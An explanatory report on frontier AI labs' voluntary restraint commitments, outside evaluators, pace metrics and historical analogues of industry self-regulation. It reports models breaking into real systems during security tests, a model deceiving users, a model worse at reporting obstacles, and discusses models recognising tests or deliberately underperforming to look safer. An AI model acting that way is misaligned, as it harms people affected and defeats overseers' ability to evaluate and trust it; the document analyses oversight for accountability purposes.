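- If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
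- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will delay until its own safety is at least as good.

Neither applies when several labs are close together and at least one is careless, which is when a promise to stop would matter most. Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but it doesn't promise to.

Amodei said more broadly that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he named no test that would show this. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, argues that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible. Lifland and his colleagues expect that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress. Amodei and Lifland have much of the same public evidence but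 disagree about whether it is already time to stop, so an outsider can hardly predict when Amodei would change his mind.

The 2026 policy also adds duties that Anthropic can't easily skip without anyone noticing. Every three to six months, it must publish a report on its models' risks and explain why the benefits justify those risks. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic must also publish a roadmap of safety goals and publicly grade its progress.

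Anthropic has met at least one of those goals early. In February 2026 it set out to build, by January 1, 2027, an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outside hackers in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on October 6. Anthropic assessed its own work, but it had written down the goal, the comparison and the date beforehand.

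### The threshold of November 2026

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if AI capabilities progress at least twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and at least twice as fast as Anthropic has ever seen over a long period without that help. In this second case, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to speed up further.

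Doubling the rate here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement. At double the rate, one year would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three public versions of Anthropic's stock market filing. On October 26, Anthropic wrote that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On November 2, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on November 10 that it had met it, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

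A day before the last filing, Anthropic had written in a system card that it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July.

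Acting on a forecast makes sense, because by the time faster progress appears in test results, the research that produced it has already been done. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast, and Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them. Zinner also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the public learned of the decision from a document for investors.

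Anthropic had revised the definition of the threshold twice that year. In July it made the threshold harder to meet by specifying that a steady or slowing overall rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Four months later Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, so there is little sign that it changed the definition to escape the consequences.

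The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to a Swedish summary, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). At this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment and a full record of critical development work, which AI will search for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans to report on all this, with outside review, but the plan does not include a pause.

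Anthropic's promise to delay if it is clearly ahead probably didn't apply either. The company would have needed clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a similar model, and Amodei says that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute nevertheless condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

The same finding might have forced Anthropic to stop under the policy it had dropped in February. The 2025 version had a similar threshold, also defined as two years of progress in one year. Beyond that threshold, Anthropic would have had to pause unless its security was strong enough to protect its model weights from state-level attackers. It isn't certain that Anthropic had crossed the old threshold, because it used a different baseline, the average pace of progress from 2018 to 2024.

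Twenty days after the filing, Amodei postponed the next training run until January and gave the security of model weights as one of his two reasons. That suggests Anthropic did not consider its security good enough for the next generation of models. The delay was therefore close to what the old promise might have required, except that the 2025 policy would have tied the restart to a security standard written in advance. Anthropic can now decide in January what level of security is good enough.

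In October Anthropic also promised to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Training is due to start the same month.

### If a rival goes first

OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". Its own conditions require it to first rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

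Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism, including from Tegmark. Other labs had also qualified their promises. Anthropic had adopted its broader exception in 2024, and in February 2025 Google DeepMind had written that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's use of the word "uniquely" can have much the same effect.

Labs have understandable reasons for such clauses. If an attacker needs only one unprotected model to design a weapon, then once a careless lab has released one, a second lab that withholds its own protects almost nobody and loses customers. Knowing that other labs will respond can also discourage a rival from releasing early, since it would gain less. And a company that says in advance when it will relax its rules is more honest than one that promises never to relax them and then does.

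This reasoning is much weaker for alignment than for misuse. A misaligned model can cause a disaster without any attacker, and a rival's bad model doesn't make it safer. If two labs each run a model with an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.75%. The second model adds 4.75 percentage points, so a lab that cites a rival's carelessness to excuse its own misaligned model would add almost as much risk as the rival did.

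Such clauses also tie each lab's standards to those of the least careful lab. OpenAI promises to remain more protective than the rival, but if the rival has no safeguards, even weak ones would meet that promise. Other labs might then cite OpenAI's lower standard to relax their own. One reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause was the same danger that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

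OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met the four conditions, although the public acknowledgement would let others object. OpenAI is not known to have used the clause. When it released GPT-6 Astra, which posed a possible Critical risk, it relied on its own safeguards and did not point to a rival's lack of them.

### How well do labs keep their word?

Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight commitments into detailed criteria and checked each company's public record against them. OpenAI did best with 83%, but the average was only 53%.

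The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Since Wang and colleagues could count only what companies had disclosed, a low score may reflect secrecy rather than poor security. But outsiders have little reason to rely on a promised safeguard they can't see.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They measure the quality of the written promises, not whether companies keep them.

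The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers both promises and practice. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. None of the eight companies graded got more than a D for existential safety, which includes having a credible plan for controlling AI far more capable than people. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, so it is not neutral, though the panel gave the grades. The grades predate Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause.

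None of these studies shows directly whether a lab would stop when its own rules required it, because that situation has rarely arisen. Three disputes give better evidence of what labs do when a promise conflicts with a release.

The first concerned Google. On March 25, 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, Google's equivalent of a system card. Google called the release experimental and said it would publish the card once the model became generally available. But within days anyone could use the model for free in the Gemini app. Google published a short model card 22 days after the release, on April 16.

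In August, 60 British members of parliament signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that its models went through rigorous safety checks. Google may well have done the tests in time. But the 2023 commitments called for a report on every significant new public release, and labelling a widely available model experimental is a poor reason for delaying the report.

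The second dispute was over how to interpret a rule. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, a rating that calls for safeguards against misalignment as well as misuse. OpenAI replied that the misalignment safeguards were required only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, but admitted that the rule's wording was ambiguous.

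In the third case, OpenAI found in August 2026 that Astra might have reached the Critical level, at which the 2025 framework called for a halt to further development. OpenAI halted only part of its work on the model. Whether it kept its promise depends on whether "development" includes the rest of that work, and on whether the rule applies to a model that only might be Critical. The pause was real and expensive, so it would be unfair to say that OpenAI ignored its framework, but it read the rule more narrowly than most readers would have expected.

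### The White House accord of 2026

The newest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six company leaders signed on September 29, 2026, the day after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six as Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

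The accord calls for four layers of controls and audits at every company that trains and deploys frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses whether the controls work.
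4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. They accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but the accord itself has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

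The four layers don't commit companies to delaying a model. Companies must fix the problems they find, but not necessarily before release, and no outsider can make them wait. OpenAI already had a stronger arrangement in one respect, because since 2024 a committee of its board has been able to delay a launch until the company resolves safety concerns.

Deutscher (2026) reported in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the signatories also stated that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Zuckerberg had said something similar two weeks earlier when he refused to join a coordinated slowdown, which may explain why he and Amodei could both sign. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution"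 crowns day of accelerating ambition*, thought Sacks was treating the job as done.

Much of the accord described what the companies were already doing. Deutscher noted that the leading labs had internal controls, but that these did not always work, as the attack on Hugging Face had shown. Basu cites a New York Times report from the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A second team that checks the controls will not help much if managers can ignore it. The outside auditor and the board committee could help more if they hear about the warnings.

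Anthropic has done the most on the third layer since then, by working with embedded evaluators. But Amodei had promised this more than two weeks before the accord, so little of that work is due to the accord. It is unclear how many other signatories have appointed an auditor or a board committee because they signed it.

Three of the six companies released new flagship models within two months of the signing: Meta in October, and Anthropic and OpenAI in November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shows how little the accord restricts a release. The company disclosed, as good internal controls should allow, that the model had become worse at reporting obstacles, and released it anyway.

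## Can outsiders tell whether restraint is real?

A promise to hold a model back is more credible if someone outside the lab can check it. An outsider would need to know whether the model exists, whether staff are using it internally, how it did on alignment tests, and why the lab held it back. Labs publish some of this information, often late and mostly in their own words.

| What an outsider needs to know | What is public now |
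|---|---|
| Does the model exist? | What the lab chooses to announce, plus Anthropic's periodic risk reports, which cover some unreleased models |
| Is it in use inside the company? | Some details, usually weeks or months afterwards |
| How did it do on alignment tests? | Many results for released models, few or none for cancelled ones |
| Why did the lab hold it back? | The lab's own explanation |

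Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely for six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covered a model, called only Model 2, that existed by mid-July and was slightly more capable overall than anything the company had released. These reports appear only every three to six months, so staff could use a model for months before the public hears of it.

Labs usually publish test results only when they release a model, so the public learns least about the models they withhold. OpenAI published a long system card for GPT-6.2 Astra but no scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had cancelled for misbehaving.

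To judge the reason for a delay, an outsider would also need the lab's original schedule.

### What METR concluded from Anthropic's risk report

METR, the nonprofit that has examined Anthropic most closely, published two major assessments in the autumn of 2026. The first, on October 20, dealt with Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. In its August report, Anthropic had raised that rating from "very low."

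Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic was checking the document.

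METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

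If a model is safe because it is weak, its safety is little evidence that a stronger successor will be safe. An outside review makes Anthropic's later delay more believable, because it found the company's evidence on alignment thin six weeks before Amodei gave alignment as a reason for postponing the next training run.

METR had reached a similar verdict in the spring on the risk that Anthropic's models could automate research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It thought that Anthropic had not shown the risk to be very low. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

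### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal figures on training compute, headcount, the use of AI and test scores, including those of unreleased models. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

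The main public evidence is an index that combines many tests into one score for each model. Anthropic's version is called the AECI. An online explainer, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, describes the underlying method, item response theory, which gives every model a capability *C* and every test a difficulty *D* on the same scale. In a common form of the method, a model's expected score on a test is:

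1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *a* is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Analysts choose the values that best fit all the known results, which lets them compare two models that were never run on the same test.

METR estimated that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that either the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models or Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

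Overall, METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress in messier work could be slower.

Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a fair reason, since publishing ways to speed up research would defeat the purpose of pacing. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and an outsider can't tell which purpose a given redaction serves. METR had the right to disclose where its conclusions depended on redacted evidence. It listed the important gaps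 and said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Inside information still made a difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been one jump, at Mythos, and no lasting acceleration. That argument didn't hold up once the scores of unreleased models were included. Even well-informed outsiders had expected less acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

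Anthropic's public and private accounts had also differed. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two but considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Both versions may be defensible, but Anthropic's own threshold for AI-accelerated research used a factor of two, so outsiders needed to know about the uncertainty. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company to see the rest.

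### Evaluators with desks inside the lab

In September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would have embedded evaluators. He wants them to verify that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, to report incidents, and to help assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. He called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

Such a team could check much of what outsiders cannot. It could compare the planned start of a training run with the actual one, see what the reserved computers were used for in the meantime, and search the logs for forbidden uses of a model during Anthropic's 14-day waiting period. It could also ask the engineers whether safety was the real reason for a delay.

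Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, on September 18. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access, and that Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and talking to others, including Hugging Face. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR's team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. But Anthropic could still redact confidential information from the November assessment, so the public may not see all the evidence.

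Preparing for outside scrutiny has already exposed an incident Anthropic had missed. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of Claude's work, the company disclosed three incidents in which the model had broken into real systems during security tests. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, staff noticed a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

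Six evaluators cannot read hundreds of millions of transcripts, so they will need AI to select the important ones. Anthropic used Claude for part of its own search. If the evaluators also used Claude, they would be relying on Anthropic's model to help them check Anthropic.

#### Are they like bank supervisors?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But those supervisors have the legal power to demand records and order changes, and the bank cannot send them away. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company cannot revoke.

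Gyges is right about authority. METR can criticise a decision but can't block it, and it needs the labs' goodwill to get access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the result of a pilot with several labs, acknowledges that the need for good working relationships affected its design. For example, a company could withdraw without METR telling the public.

Embedded evaluators have one advantage over bank supervisors. METR publishes its conclusions, while bank supervisors generally keep their findings confidential. Supervisors' legal powers aren't always enough either. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had seen serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

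#### How independent are they?

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab employees. Gyges thinks that under the independence rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

METR's record offers some evidence of its independence. For the November assessment, it accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment, and it has publicly contradicted the company several times. Friendship could still influence which questions evaluators ask or how hard they press, and readers of a published report would not see that.

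Accenture's conflict of interest is easier to see. Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. But Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic says pooled or government money would be better, but neither source exists yet. It also acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. Until there are, each lab can choose its own evaluators and negotiate its own terms.

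### Why is the pace of AI hard to measure?

Even with perfect access, evaluators would need something to measure. If labs agreed to slow down by half, they would have to agree on which quantity to halve.

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, seems like the obvious thing for outsiders to check. Chips are expensive physical objects that use a lot of electricity, so they are hard to hide. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic itself has called compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research.

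But compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that most of the recent growth in capabilities has come from better algorithms. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discloses that the company trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. California's frontier AI law uses that number as its threshold for a frontier model. Outsiders had typically overestimated how much compute was used to train Claude models.

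A lab could still make a lot of progress under a fixed limit on training compute. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, algorithms become three times as efficient. At that rate, a lab that used the same amount of compute for two years would still make a ninefold gain in efficiency. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, so anyone monitoring compute alone would probably have missed it.

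Limits on compute could still slow research, because researchers need chips to test ideas, whatever the size of the final training run. Kaplan considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for research.

In November Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI suggested another measure, pretraining loss. The lower the loss, the better a model predicts text after pretraining. Each lab would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures back to GPT-3.5, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's.

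Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw three problems. Pretraining loss does not reflect what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. A lab can change the figure by adjusting how it trains or tests the model. And a limit on loss would encourage labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

The figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, illustrate the first problem:

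| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores well below o3, which had much more reinforcement learning. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Each lab measures loss on its own code, so only the trends can be compared directly between labs.

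Kaplan proposes using several measures together, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic intends to share such data with OpenAI and others. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic had published in September, also gives figures on how much of the company's research AI does, how well staff oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute.

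These measures track the danger more closely than compute does, but outsiders would find them much harder to verify. Someone can count the chips in a data centre, but evidence on how much AI speeds up research is the kind Anthropic redacted. A workable agreement might need both, using compute as a rough check that a lab isn't cheating and the other measures to decide when it should slow down.

Capability scores also become less informative as models improve. Suppose *a* is 1 in the index's formula and a model's capability rises by one point. On a test that matches its level, its score rises from 50% to 73%. On a test that is too easy for it, the same gain might raise its score from 98.2% to 99.3%, which is hard to distinguish from random variation. Researchers then need harder tests, which take time and money to build. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model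 capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure while they are growing quickly.

### What if the model knows it is a test?

Another weakness of alignment tests, which came up with GPT-6.2 Astra, is that a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real work. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

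Test scores could be misleading if a model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in the tests it recognises. It will misbehave in only 0.2% of tests. A successor that misbehaves in 4% of real tasks but recognises 95% of tests will also score 0.2%. Its developers would see no change in the score, although the rate of misbehaviour in real tasks had doubled.

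If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, repeating the same tests would not reveal the problem. It would only give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves when tested. A good score is therefore weaker evidence for releasing a model than a bad score is for holding it back. When OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra deceived users more often than its predecessor, test awareness was unlikely to be the explanation, since it would normally make a model look better.

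Capability tests can also mislead if a model deliberately does worse than it could. Anthropic considers strong hidden capabilities unlikely but lists them as another limitation. METR believed the risk was low in July mainly because the models were not very capable, so its judgement also assumes they were not hiding much ability.

A model can also mistake real work for a test, which may make it less careful about the consequences. In Anthropic's four security incidents, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was attacking real systems.

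A lab that decides on a release mainly from alignment scores is taking a risk it can't measure well. It can reduce that risk by also studying how the model behaves in ordinary work inside the company, releasing it to outsiders in stages, and limiting what it can access. Evaluators embedded in the lab could read records of that work, which appear in a system card only if the lab decides to include them.

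## How has voluntary restraint fared in other fields?

AI labs have been promising restraint for only a few years, too short a time to show much about how long such promises last. Other fields have longer records. Biologists voluntarily stopped risky experiments twice, first for about seven months and then for about a year. The chemical industry's programme has lasted for decades, but its members cut pollution no faster than other companies. The nuclear industry's peer inspections, which were backed by a government regulator, worked better.

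### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some feared that altered bacteria might spread among people. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists worldwide to join them in putting off two types of experiment. One type gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other linked DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself.

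The eleven signers admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile work. They could not enforce the moratorium, and many scientists protested. Yet everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It probably helped that the signers had described the experiments precisely enough for a biologist to tell whether a planned one was off limits. They had also proposed an international meeting early the following year as a next step.

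About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar Conference Center in California in February 1975, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. They decided, though not unanimously, that recombinant DNA research should go ahead under strict guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this work in the United States, issued guidelines in July 1976. These required riskier experiments to use stronger physical barriers, up to airlocks and showers on exit, and weakened bacteria that were very unlikely to survive outside the lab.

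Congress passed no law on the subject, but the NIH could withhold money from anyone who ignored the guidelines, a sanction the moratorium had lacked. Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal, so biologists never had to decide whether to keep waiting as evidence of danger grew.

### The H5N1 pause

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. By December 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, had created versions that could spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a model for people. That month the US government asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to publish only the main conclusions and leave out details that could help others repeat the work (Scientific American, *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research*, 2012).

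A month later, 39 researchers agreed to pause experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals for 60 days, according to Research Professional News' *Researchers agree influenza research moratorium* (2012). CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* reports that the chair of the US government's biosecurity advisory board had promoted the idea with Fouchier and Kawaoka. The pause was voluntary, but the researchers knew that governments were already watching them.

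Researchers extended their voluntary pause on H5N1 avian flu transmission research to give governments time to review lab safety. Nobody inspected labs to enforce the pause, and the safety reviews did not produce a common standard. Canada's public health agency called for containment level 4, the highest, while the Dutch government's advisers accepted an enhanced level 3. In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that work should resume wherever researchers had their governments' approval.

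In January 2013 the researchers declared the moratorium over, saying its aims had been met "in some countries" and nearly met in others (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*). They had waited about six times as long as they first promised. But they decided for themselves when to restart their experiments, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their own training runs.

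### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the main American trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets, so in theory a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper.

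Companies also assessed themselves. Each year they sent the association a report signed by the chief executive, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used reports to the Environmental Protection Agency for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

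The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than their peers, and they did not improve any faster. Members improved more slowly than non-members in two of the statistical models, but the difference was no longer significant in models that compared each company or facility with itself over time. The evidence that members improved more slowly is therefore weaker than the evidence that they improved no faster. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large improvements that the programme had not caused.

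Later research on the years 1988 to 2001 complicates this verdict. Members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants, but they had fewer accidents, by an estimated 0.7 to 3 a year per 100 plants. Companies may have worked harder to prevent accidents because an explosion is much more visible than a slow decline in emissions and also damages the company's own plant.

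The association made outside certification mandatory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that this had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents. If a lack of checking was the main problem, certification should have helped. One possible reason it didn't is that the law already required most of what the programme covered, so auditing compliance changed little. Quality Digest reported that only 25% of the programme went beyond legal requirements by 2002, down from 87% in 1988. More than 150 companies still took part in Responsible Care in 2023.

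### Nuclear inspections by peers

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power plant in March 1979 frightened the public and led American nuclear utilities to police one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded that December. In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies.

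At that time INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people, many of them on loan from other utilities, spent two weeks at the site and several more weeks on preparation and review. INPO graded each site from 1 to 5 and revealed the grades to all 26 utility chief executives together in private. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain why on the spot, and a site that got a 5 had to shut down. The industry's own insurer charged lower premiums for sites with good grades, and a utility that left INPO would probably have lost its insurance.

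Peer pressure was not always enough. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, but more than two years of further inspections, meetings and letters did not fix them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, closed the plant on March 31, 1987. The oil spill commission credited INPO's concerns with prompting the order, but the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) describes a more immediate cause, a report the NRC received a week before the closure that operators were sleeping in the control room.

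INPO had more influence after the shutdown. It convened a panel of industry experts that condemned the utility's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs. The NRC did not let the plant reopen until April 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. INPO had the expertise and standing to fault the management while the NRC used its power to keep the plant closed.

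Since the 1980s, American nuclear plants have had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and exposed their workers to less radiation. How much INPO contributed is unclear, because the NRC and the insurers were also inspecting the plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised some inspections as too lenient and asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. Still, INPO has lasted for decades and is the most successful of the four efforts.

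### What do frontier labs have?

Five conditions help to explain why some of these efforts worked better than others.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA | H5N1 | Responsible Care | INPO | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly |
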